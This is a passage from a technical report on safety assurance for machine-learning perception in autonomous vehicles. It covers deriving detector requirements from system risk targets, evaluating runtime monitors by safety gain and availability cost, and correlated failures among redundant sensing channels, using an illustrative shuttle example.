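A better score would help only partly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes one that accounts for detection time. In its results, two detectors with similar precision (0.50 and 0.43) have very different safety scores (0.47 and 0.19). But the paper notes that the score covers only perception and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, report that high recall does not necessarily mean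 safe operation, nor low recall unsafe operation. They found little work that systematically derives requirements for a model from those for the system.

### Keeping the requirements separate

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets separate limits on different kinds of error in a lane detector for a car that steers itself along a motorway. The probability of the car leaving its safe area must be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, the paper derives a requirement that the perception system's estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. The trained model must then achieve recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995, and meet a further limit on position error. Because these limits are separate, a developer can't make up for missed lane markings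 by reporting fewer false ones.

Even so, one step in this chain rests on judgement. A calculation that allows for errors persisting from frame to frame gives a required accuracy of at least 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower this to 0.889, citing mitigations elsewhere in the design and the results of offline validation. This raises the permitted error rate fourfold, from 2.7% to 11.1% of frames, but the paper gives no figure for how many errors those mitigations stop. An assessor should ask for one, because the model's lower accuracy requirement depends on what the mitigations achieve.

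The position limit is also flawed because it requires a mean squared error below "0.66 m", but squaring an error in metres gives square metres. A detector that was always wrong by 0.8 metres would pass, because its mean squared error would be 0.64 square metres.

Aviation offers a more transparent derivation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the chance of failure is:

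P(failure) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result meets the limit if p is at most about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the system would miss about 5 signs in 100,000. An earlier study of the same system used a different formula, allowed a miss rate of 0.19, and required 5 detections to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, the system would then miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

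Pai accepts that successive images of the same sign are not independent, but argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements, provided nobody uses it to verify that the finished system meets them. This condition is essential because a detector that missed one sign in ten, and missed that sign in every image, would meet the requirement of 0.1 per image but miss signs at 500 times the system's limit. The shuttle's maker could use a similar formula to give the detector's developers a target per image, but it would have to test whole encounters to find out whether the shuttle meets its limit. Pai also says his requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false detections.

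### Where a mitigation breaks the chain

Burton describes how a weakness in a trained model can lead to harm. A cause, such as a shortage of training images of children in fog, leaves an insufficiency in the model, in this case poor generalisation. When a child stands in the road in fog, the insufficiency produces an error in which the detector misses the child. The error becomes a failure if nothing else in the machine-learning system compensates for it and the shuttle drives on.

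Development-time mitigations act on the early part of this chain. Adding images of children in fog removes a cause, and a different model design might generalise better from the same images. Operation-time mitigations, such as the monitor and the radar check, leave the insufficiency in place and are meant to stop an error from becoming a failure. Burton treats measures outside the machine-learning system, such as driving more slowly in bad weather, as a change to the requirements. A slower shuttle can stop in a shorter distance, so its detector doesn't have to find people as early.

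The maker must count each effect of a mitigation only once. Better training reduces the number of misses, so its effect is already included in the detector's 1,000 misses per million and does not count towards the 99%. If retraining halved the misses to 500, the operation-time mitigations would have to stop only 98% of them. A lower speed limit could reduce the number of misses, by giving the detector more images before it is too late to stop, and could also reduce the share of misses that injure someone. The maker may claim both effects but needs separate evidence for each.

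The right measure also depends on the kind of error. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector includes these cases.

| Error | Cause | Development-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Incomplete specification of what to detect | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False detection | Misleading patterns in the training data | Changes to the training set | Checks on the output |
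| False detection | Conditions in use differ from those in training | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

A simple program can reject some false detections, such as a "pedestrian" that appears in only one image or moves at 100 kilometres an hour. Missed pedestrians are harder to catch because they often leave nothing in the output to check. The program may detect that someone it was already following has disappeared, but finding a person whom the detector never marked takes another source of information, such as radar.

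Burton notes that there may be no effective measure during operation for some missed detections, so measures during development must do more to reduce them. If later checks remove most false detections, developers can train the model to miss fewer people and accept some extra false detections. Average precision might not improve as a result, even if the shuttle became safer.

### Required diagnostic coverage

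Diagnostic coverage is the share of a given class of errors that an operation-time mitigation detects. Burton's final condition links the coverage needed to the performance of the model. For each class of error or insufficiency k, from 1 to n, the developers have to show that:

E_k ≥ VT_k and OT_k ≥ DC_k

If this holds for every class, they may infer that:

1 − λ ≥ AC

E_k is the measured result for a relevant property of the model, such as how often it detects people in fog, and VT_k is the validation target for that property. OT_k is the share of class k that the operation-time mitigations detect, and DC_k is the required share. The model must meet the target for each property, and the mitigations must detect the required share of each class of remaining errors. The last step is an inference from evidence rather than a proof, and Burton writes that the developers should make this "leap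 of faith" as small as possible.

Burton gives no formula for setting DC_k. One simple approach is to add up the errors that get through:

λ = sum over all classes of (errors in the class per encounter) × (1 − coverage of the class)

This assumes that detecting an error also prevents the injury. If a monitor detected a missed pedestrian too late for the shuttle to slow down, the detection would count towards coverage without preventing the injury, so the maker should count only errors detected in time.

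For the shuttle, the 1,000 misses per million encounters consist of 450 in clear weather and 550 in fog. If the mitigations stop 99.8% of the clear-weather misses and 98% of the fog misses from causing injury, about 1 injury remains in clear weather and 11 in fog, which exceeds the shuttle's limit of 10. Better performance in clear weather cannot fix this, because the injuries in fog alone exceed the limit. With clear-weather coverage unchanged, the mitigations would have to stop about 98.4% of misses in fog. The maker could also train the detector to miss fewer people in fog, or take dense fog out of the ODD.

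The maker can divide the required coverage between mitigations in the same way. If the monitor stops 90% of all misses, the radar check has to stop 90% of the remaining misses for the two to reach 99%. A 90% success rate on all misses would not be enough to show this, because the radar check may be weakest on the misses that get past the monitor.

### Components that engineers class as not safety-relevant

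These calculations cover only components that engineers recognise as relevant to safety. Under ISO 26262, a component that gets no integrity level is classed as quality management (QM), which requires only ordinary quality processes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI component in this class can still raise a vehicle's risk above its acceptance criterion.

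One example is a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module checks whether the car is on a suitable road. If the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, the module may wrongly locate it on the motorway and offer the function. If the driver accepts, the car calculates a wrong path and leaves its lane. ISO 26262 classes the function as QM because such situations are rare and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of residual risk for the same hazard, however rare the situation is, because it could cause severe injury and drivers cannot always control it.

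The example shows how the two standards can disagree, but not how often QM components cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion rather than measuring it. They then require the module, among other things, to classify the road with at least 99% accuracy and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the vehicle's confidence that it is on a suitable road falls below 0.80, it must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. Developers would compare test results with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres and tighten the requirements if the vehicle missed it.

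The same calculation applies here as for the shuttle. At 100 kilometres an hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, a thousand times the target rate. If every false classification could lead to an undesired event, the confidence check, the driver and any other safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of them from doing so. The paper does not work out this share, so a vehicle could meet all the paper's requirements and still miss its target.

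The shuttle might have a similar module that judges visibility and takes the shuttle out of service in dense fog. If the maker has left dense fog out of the ODD, the detector's figure of 1,000 misses per million encounters does not cover the driving that happens when the module wrongly reports good visibility. The maker therefore has to treat the module as a mitigation and limit how often it may be wrong, even though engineers could class it as QM because it neither steers nor brakes.

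## Measuring what a mitigation is worth

The shuttle's mitigations must together stop 99% of the detector's misses from injuring someone. The maker measures each mitigation's contribution by running the same system with and without it, on encounters like those on the route, and comparing the harm. Many published tests of monitors measure something easier, such as how often the monitor classifies an image correctly, but a monitor can do well on such a test and prevent very few accidents.

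A simulator can repeat an encounter exactly, which is impossible in the real world. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at intervals during a task, then restarted it from the same state with different responses to an alarm. This comparison is valid only if a restart with nothing changed reproduces the original run. *RESCUE* checked 3,000 restarts, and every one followed the recorded movements exactly. A recording of real traffic can't show what would happen after the monitor slows the shuttle, because the camera would then see a different scene from the one recorded.

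### Gain, residual hazard and cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, divide the comparison into three measures. Each test input gets a safety score S, which adds up how safe the situation is from that moment on, and a mission score M, which adds up how well the system does its job. Averaged over the test inputs, the measures are:

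safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The perfect model is a hypothetical one that makes no errors. Adding the first two lines cancels S(with monitor) and leaves:

safety gain + residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(without monitor)

The right-hand side is the hazard without the monitor. It depends only on the model and the test data, so it must be the same for every monitor tested on them. An assessor can check a table of results by confirming that it is.

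Suppose a detector gets 7 of 10 images right, and a monitor raises an alarm on 2 of the 3 errors and 1 of the 7 correct outputs. An image scores 0 for safety if the monitor misses an error, and 0 for the mission if the monitor raises an alarm on a correct output. All other images score 1.

| Images | Detector | Monitor | Safety without monitor | Safety with monitor | Mission without monitor | Mission with monitor |
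|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Right | Silent | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | Right | Alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | Alarm | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Wrong | Silent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total 10 | | | 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The safety gain is (9 − 7) ÷ 10 = 0.2. A perfect model would score 10 for safety, so the residual hazard is (10 − 9) ÷ 10 = 0.1. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.3, which is the hazard without the monitor and equals the detector's error rate. The availability cost is (10 − 9) ÷ 10 = 0.1. Dividing the safety gain by the hazard without the monitor gives 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 67%. When every error counts the same, this ratio is the monitor's diagnostic coverage.

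### Counting accidents instead of errors

Some detection errors on the road are more dangerous than others. For example, a detector can miss someone on the far pavement without putting anyone in danger. Guerin and colleagues use a driving simulator to show how much the choice of score matters. In their scene, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and the car brakes when its detector places a person in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car when image contrast is too low or when detections change implausibly from one image to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of image damage, such as smoke, rain and sensor noise, and scored the monitor in two ways.

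| What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside. By the second, it prevents about 4 out of 8 collisions, but the car loses 80% of its driving time. It loses this much because it stays stopped for the rest of the run after any alarm, so one false alarm near the start wastes almost the whole run. A real car would move off again and lose less time. But a real car would also need some distance to stop, while the simulated one stops instantly, so the monitor might prevent fewer collisions on a road.

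The benefit also depends on what the system does after an alarm and whether it still has time to do it. In one of the test sets that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used, a robot arm failed 66 tasks. They checked whether each failed run had any moment from which the arm still had at least an even chance of success. There was such a moment in 14 runs if the arm just carried on, and in 34 if it could also follow a fixed routine of letting go, pulling back and trying again. In the other 32, neither response would have helped, however early or accurate the alarm. The shuttle's maker should therefore test the monitor together with the slowing it triggers.

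### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the three measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They used a public collection of synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. They kept the 7,868 of its 12,212 training images that fell within the distances and angles of a normal approach, which they took as the ODD. They trained the network, a small version of the YOLOv5 detector, on 6,410 of these images, covering 22 runways, and tuned it on the remaining 1,458, covering 5 others. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways. Separating the images by runway matters because a network can otherwise score well by recognising a runway it has already seen.

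An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little. Without a monitor, the hazard was 0.202, meaning that about one image in five had an error. This does not quite agree with the published recall of 0.781, which implies that at least 21.9% of the images should have an error, because each test image contains one runway.

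The three monitors look for different signs of trouble:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, taken from other sensors, with the limits of a normal approach.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects an image if any value is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The internal monitor compares values in the network's last layer with the ranges recorded for correct detections during training.

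| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| ODD and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Image and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together the monitors remove 48% of the errors, but they also reject images the network got right, which make up 31% of all images. This table isolates what each monitor contributes, which few safety cases do. Adding any one monitor to the other two raises the gain by 0.023 to 0.026, a little over half of what it achieves alone, because the monitors catch some of the same errors.

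The result looks weaker when compared with random rejection. All three monitors together reject 40.8% of the images (0.097 + 0.311). Rejecting the same number at random would remove 40.8% of the errors, a gain of 0.082, so using the monitors adds only 0.015. Of the images that remain, 17.7% still have errors, compared with 20.2% before. The internal monitor does best on this comparison, rejecting 10.6% of the images with nearly twice the gain of random rejection. The ODD and image monitors do only slightly better than random rejection.

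Dario and colleagues then applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. They left out the ODD monitor because it uses position data, which image corruption does not change. The table shows three of the fifteen cases.

| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | Image monitor: gain | Image monitor: cost | Internal monitor: gain | Internal monitor: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
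| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

In severe noise, the image monitor's gain and cost add up to 1, which means it rejected every image. Its residual hazard was therefore zero, as it would be for an alarm that is always on. The internal monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, caught only 6% of the errors in severe noise, fewer than random rejection would have.

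A tenth of the shuttle's encounters happen in fog. In medium fog, the image monitor rejects 79% of images and catches 76% of errors. It detects fog but does not distinguish the foggy images the network will get wrong from those it will get right. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. That may be true of a broken sensor, but it is not true of fog here. Even so, they judge that the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

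### A monitor with no measurable gain

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor with rules that people can read. The monitor sorts driving conditions, such as weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, into clusters and learns in which clusters an object detector is unreliable. They call it fuzzy because an image can belong to a cluster to some degree. They trained it on the detector's results for 6,127 driving photographs and kept another 2,626 for testing. The detector was unreliable in two of the ten clusters, one of them dark city streets at night, so they excluded those conditions from the ODD. They then tested whether the monitor caught the remaining errors.

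| Errors counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed object | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.0145 |
| Only a missed car stopped ahead | 0 | 0.00495 | 0.0320 |

The monitor caught 4% of all errors and none of the dangerous ones. Its safety gain was the lowest of the five monitors in both tests, below that of a monitor that raised alarms at random. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it improves safety without making the detector much less available, and that it compares well with the other monitors they tested. It did reduce availability the least, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have reduced it even less.

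They attribute the low gain to the restricted ODD, which left little for a monitor to improve. That is plausible for the dangerous errors, which were rare, but the detector still missed something in about 40% of the images. The readable rules may have been more useful for choosing the ODD than for monitoring, though the published results do not compare the detector's error rate with and without the restriction.

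The results also fail the check on sums. For dangerous errors, gain plus residual hazard is 0.00495 for the fuzzy monitor but 0.00567 for a neural-network monitor tested on what should be the same images. Both sums are consistent with 13 dangerous errors, divided by 2,626 images for the fuzzy monitor and about 2,290 for the neural network. If so, the neural network caught 11 of the 13, but it raised alarms on 77% of the images, and random alarms at that rate would have caught about 10. With so few errors, catching one more is very weak evidence that the monitor does better than random alarms.

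### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The image monitor in the runway study uses out-of-distribution detection, a large family of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods assume that a model works well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. But a model can handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly, and rejecting those reduces availability for no benefit. It can also make errors on familiar inputs, which the monitor then lets through. For example, the shuttle's detector might find people reliably in a snowfall it was never trained on, yet miss a child half hidden by a parked car on a sunny day, even though its training data contained many such scenes.

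Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how far detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting a classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which was easy because they knew which images they had added, and counted how many errors it would catch across 27 datasets and two neural networks. The easiest case was images of objects that the classifier had no category for, since it could only get those wrong. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in over half of the tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images. One classifier got 94% of the original images right and 80% of the same images after brightening, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error caught.

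In a comparison of six real monitors, the ranking changed with the task, so a developer who picks the best detector of unfamiliar images may not get the best detector of errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of alarm thresholds, draws the same conclusion about testing. It counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

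Test data should still include unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a monitor may detect errors well under one kind of threat and poorly under another, so developers should test it on every kind that the safety analysis has identified.

Examining a model's internals is one way to detect its errors more directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features a landing model relies on are present for a given image. An image can look normal and produce a confident output even when those features are missing, so a check on the image or the output alone would miss any resulting error.

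### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most monitors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. With a more sensitive threshold, a monitor catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so the safety gain and the loss of availability increase together. The developer therefore has to report both values for the threshold that the finished system will use.

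In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) tied thresholds for a sign classifier's accuracy to the vehicle's response. They added 25 combinations of haze and blur to 4,110 images of speed signs and measured the classifier's accuracy for each combination. Above 70% accuracy the vehicle would drive normally, between 40% and 70% it would limit its speed, and below 40% it would stop or hand over to a person. They then trained a monitor to predict the accuracy range from a single image. They warn that different boundaries could make the monitor miss more high-risk outputs or give more false warnings, and that operators may ignore or switch off a monitor that gives too many.

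Vardal and colleagues' monitor chose the right level for 92% of test images, but this measures only how well it grades damage to an image. The classifier can misread up to 30% of the signs at a level where the vehicle drives normally, and even a monitor that always chose the right level would raise no alarm for them. The 92% may also be too high because the images were divided at random after the damaged copies were made, so copies of the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test data. The runway study avoided this problem by separating its images by runway.

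A developer can calculate how many false alarms a monitor can afford. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do this for a robot arm that abandons its attempt and starts again whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Their formula for the break-even rate of false alarms amounts to:

f* = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm)

Here p is the share of attempts that would fail. In the average saving, failures that the monitor misses count as zero. If false alarms interrupt more than a share f* of the attempts that would have succeeded, the robot does better without the monitor.

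In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, or 0.159 failures per success. The monitor detected 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so stopping early saved little time. In units of one restart, the average saving per failure was 0.079 and the loss per false alarm was 1.24, since the robot had to restart and repeat work that would have succeeded. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.079 ÷ 1.24, or about 1%. The developers had set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on one set of data, and it gave 7.25% on new data, so using the monitor lost more time than it saved. Even if the monitor had recognised every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would have been only about 3%.

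No monitor was shown to cost less than never intervening, but common measures of detection quality would not have revealed this. Five such measures were favourable in 61 of 75 cases across 15 combinations of monitor and test set. One reason is that every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score based only on run length separated failures from successes perfectly.

The shuttle's monitor may still be worth having despite these results, because a failed attempt in the simulation only wasted time, so preventing one saved little. One of the monitors did reduce the total loss in three of six tests with a less reliable robot, which failed in a third or more of its attempts. The formula does show that when the errors a monitor looks for are rarer, it must raise fewer false alarms to be worthwhile. The shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. Suppose the monitor stops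 90% of the resulting injuries, and the maker judges that preventing one injury is worth 100 needless slowdowns. The monitor then breaks even if it raises false alarms in about 9% of encounters. If preventing an injury were worth only 10 slowdowns, the break-even rate would be 0.9%. These figures are illustrative, and the maker has to defend its choice of exchange rate, since a false alarm can itself hurt someone.

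### Measures taken during development

Some mitigations change how the model is trained, so developers cannot switch them off afterwards. Examples are better training data, augmentation (training on altered copies of images, for example with artificial fog) and robust training (which teaches the model to give stable outputs when its input changes slightly). To measure the effect of one mitigation, developers have to train two models that differ only in that mitigation and run both on the same test images. Training also involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the images, so they should train several models of each kind. Otherwise they may mistake a chance difference for an effect of the mitigation.

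Because both models are tested on the same images, the developers can compare them image by image in a paired test. Suppose an earlier version of the shuttle's detector missed 1,400 pedestrians per million encounters, and retraining with extra images of fog reduced this to the present 1,000. The new detector might find 700 people whom the old one missed and miss 300 whom the old one found. The totals show only the net improvement of 400, but the paired test also identifies the 300 people newly missed, so the developers can look at who they are.

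They should then check that no group of people or conditions got worse. The illustrative results by weather might be:

| Weather | Misses before retraining | Misses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 450 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 550 |
| All | 1,400 | 1,000 |

Retraining nearly halved the misses in fog but raised those in clear weather by an eighth. The developers could add more clear-weather images and train again, or argue that the trade-off is acceptable. They need the same breakdown for children, wheelchair users and anyone else the detector may recognise less reliably. They should choose the groups before the test, because with enough groups some will look worse by chance.

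Pairing can also reveal improvements that larger differences would otherwise hide. A monitor can learn what normal data look like from the classifier's training images. In their study of unfamiliar images, Guérin and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the few training images that the classifier gets wrong. Over 54 test scenarios, the average share of errors caught rose only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Results varied far more than that between scenarios, with a standard deviation of almost 0.2. Because each scenario served as its own comparison, a statistical test could still show that the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance. The same test detected a slight loss of precision, too small to change the rounded average of 0.68.

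The BSI haze test included no comparison of this kind. In that test, the traffic-sign model that Hawkins describes met its target of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. In the haze formula that Vardal and colleagues use, that setting makes each pixel an equal mix of its original colour and the haze colour. The developers had taken several measures that might have helped. They added synthetic images of fog, rain and glare, started from a network already trained for an autonomous truck, blended pairs of training images, adjusted the learning rate during training, and picked the best of many candidate models.

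Meeting the target does not show what any one of these measures contributed. The model might have reached 0.5 without the synthetic fog images, and if so, the safety case should give them no credit. To find out, the developers would have to train the same model without them and repeat the test. Hawkins writes that the development log records the improvements seen during training, but the published case does not include them.

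Even that comparison would leave doubt about real fog, because the developers made both the training fog and the test haze with simple mathematical models. A network can learn to perform better in artificial haze without improving in the real thing. The comparison would be more convincing if the test also included photographs taken in fog.

Engineers working on automated driving have proposed a procedure called evidence workstreams, which makes this kind of test part of development. It has four roles:

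- The method developer implements the measure, states what data it needs and helps to define how to score it.
- The data engineer builds and manages the datasets and checks how well they cover the conditions of use.
- The test engineer designs the effectiveness test, including the test data it needs.
- The safety engineer checks that the measure and the test results are valid and turns them into evidence for the safety case.

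The team keeps a ranked catalogue of possible measures for each known insufficiency. For the shuttle's weakness in fog, the catalogue might list extra photographs, synthetic fog and a different network design. The test engineer designs the effectiveness test before anyone implements the measure, and the data engineer checks that there is enough data for a statistically meaningful result. The method developer then implements the highest-ranked measures and runs the tests. If a measure proves effective, the team adds it to the system, and the safety engineer can use the test result as evidence.

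If it doesn't, the team can improve the measure or combine it with others and test again, or take another from the catalogue. It can also go back to the requirements and the system design, for example by adding a sensor or taking dense fog out of the ODD. The weak point is that the method developer tests their own measure. An assessor should ask for proof that the team fixed the test and the pass mark beforehand, and for the results of the measures that failed. If a team tries ten variants and reports only the best, part of the reported improvement is probably luck.

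### What the shuttle's monitor achieves

The maker tests the monitor in simulated encounters that match the route's mix of weather, light and pedestrians. It runs each encounter twice, once with the monitor off and once with it on, and leaves the radar check off both times. As before, it counts every pedestrian whom the shuttle fails to detect or slow down for in time as an injury. The illustrative results per million encounters are:

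| | Number | As a score |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries without the monitor | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| Injuries the monitor prevents (safety gain) | 900 | 0.0009 |
| Injuries that remain (residual hazard) | 100 | 0.0001 |

The monitor therefore catches 90% of the misses, but this average may hide a weakness in fog, where the detector misses 550 people per million encounters. If all 100 remaining injuries happened in fog, the monitor would catch only 82% of the misses there, so the maker has to report results for the two kinds of weather separately.

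Suppose the monitor also slows the shuttle needlessly in 1% of the encounters in which the detector has found the pedestrian. That is about 10,000 false alarms per million encounters, or 11 for each injury prevented. The true number is higher, because the monitor can also raise false alarms on an empty road, and the shuttle drives about 33 kilometres between encounters. The maker has to measure those alarms over whole journeys.

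The radar check still has to prevent 90 of the 100 injuries that remain.

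## Overlap between mitigations and the harm they can add

On its own, the shuttle's radar check stops 95% of the detector's misses from injuring someone. But when the maker runs it on the 100 encounters where the monitor fails to prevent an injury, it prevents only 60 of the injuries, fewer than the 90 needed. These figures are illustrative, like the others for the shuttle, but researchers have measured the same kind of shortfall in real systems.

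### Why the benefits do not multiply

The chance that two mitigations both fail to stop an error is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The last factor is a conditional probability, because it covers only the errors that have already got past the first mitigation. The maker may replace it with the second mitigation's overall failure rate only if the two fail independently:

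P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The monitor fails on 10% of the detector's misses and the radar check on 5%. The radar check fails on 40% of the misses that get past the monitor, so both fail on 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of misses, which leaves 40 injuries per million encounters. If they failed independently, both would fail on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of misses, leaving 5 injuries. The 1,000 misses divide up as follows.

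| | Radar check works | Radar check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor works | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Monitor fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Testing the two mitigations separately gives only the totals. With those totals, the cell where both fail could hold any number from 0 to 50, so a maker who has only separate tests should assume 50.

A mitigation's benefit also depends on which others are already in place. The monitor prevents 900 injuries on its own, but the radar check would prevent 890 of them anyway, so adding the monitor to the radar check prevents only 10 more. A safety case that credits both mitigations with preventing those 890 injuries counts them twice.

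Two mitigations can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some encounters are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of the detector's errors are hard to catch. Each of two mitigations catches every easy error and, independently of the other, half of the hard ones. Each then fails on 10% of errors, and multiplying these rates suggests that both fail on 1%. But both actually fail on a quarter of the hard errors, which is 5% of all errors. For the shuttle, a hard case might be a small child half hidden by a parked car, who fills few pixels in the image and returns a weak radar echo beside a large metal object.

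A single fault can also affect several sensors. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify faults in cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) by origin. Some can occur in all three, such as wrong time stamps, lost data and vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another. Others are combinations, such as a misaligned sensor in fog. Their open-source toolkit adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to sensor recordings. The shuttle's maker could use it to look for faults that disable the detector and the radar check at the same time.

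### How dependent redundant channels are

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) contains the usual argument for redundancy. If one sensing channel fails with probability p, two independent channels fail together with probability p². Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work out what happens if the channels are not independent. For two channels with the same small failure probability p:

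P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two channels' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each channel fails once in 1,000 encounters, independent channels fail together once in a million. With a correlation of 0.01, they fail together 11 times in a million. With a correlation of 0.6, they fail together about 600 times in a million, so the second channel removes only 40% of the first one's failures.

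Correlations of about 0.6 between the errors of similar networks are realistic. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and to classify small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Giving each network a different half of the images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Adding a layer to one network or changing how its weights were initialised made almost no difference. A correlation of 0.58 on letters means that when one network misread a letter, the other also misread it 62% of the time, although each misread only about 10% of letters overall.

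Training the networks to make their errors on different letters brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Giving each network a different view of the same object worked better. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. Even so, all five were wrong together on about 3% of digits, roughly 30 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

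*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared a wider range of models. Two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, made strongly correlated errors on photographs, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other types of model. Correlations were more widespread among large language models adapted to classify financial news. These models all share the same basic design. This suggests that a monitor should use a different method from the detector, since a slightly altered copy of the detector's network would repeat many of its errors.

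None of these experiments used driving sensors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same recorded traffic scenes and noted which of them found each of 187,544 objects. They did not test for independence, but this is easy to do from their published percentages. The table's fourth column is the product of the second and third.

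| Objects | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| All objects within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

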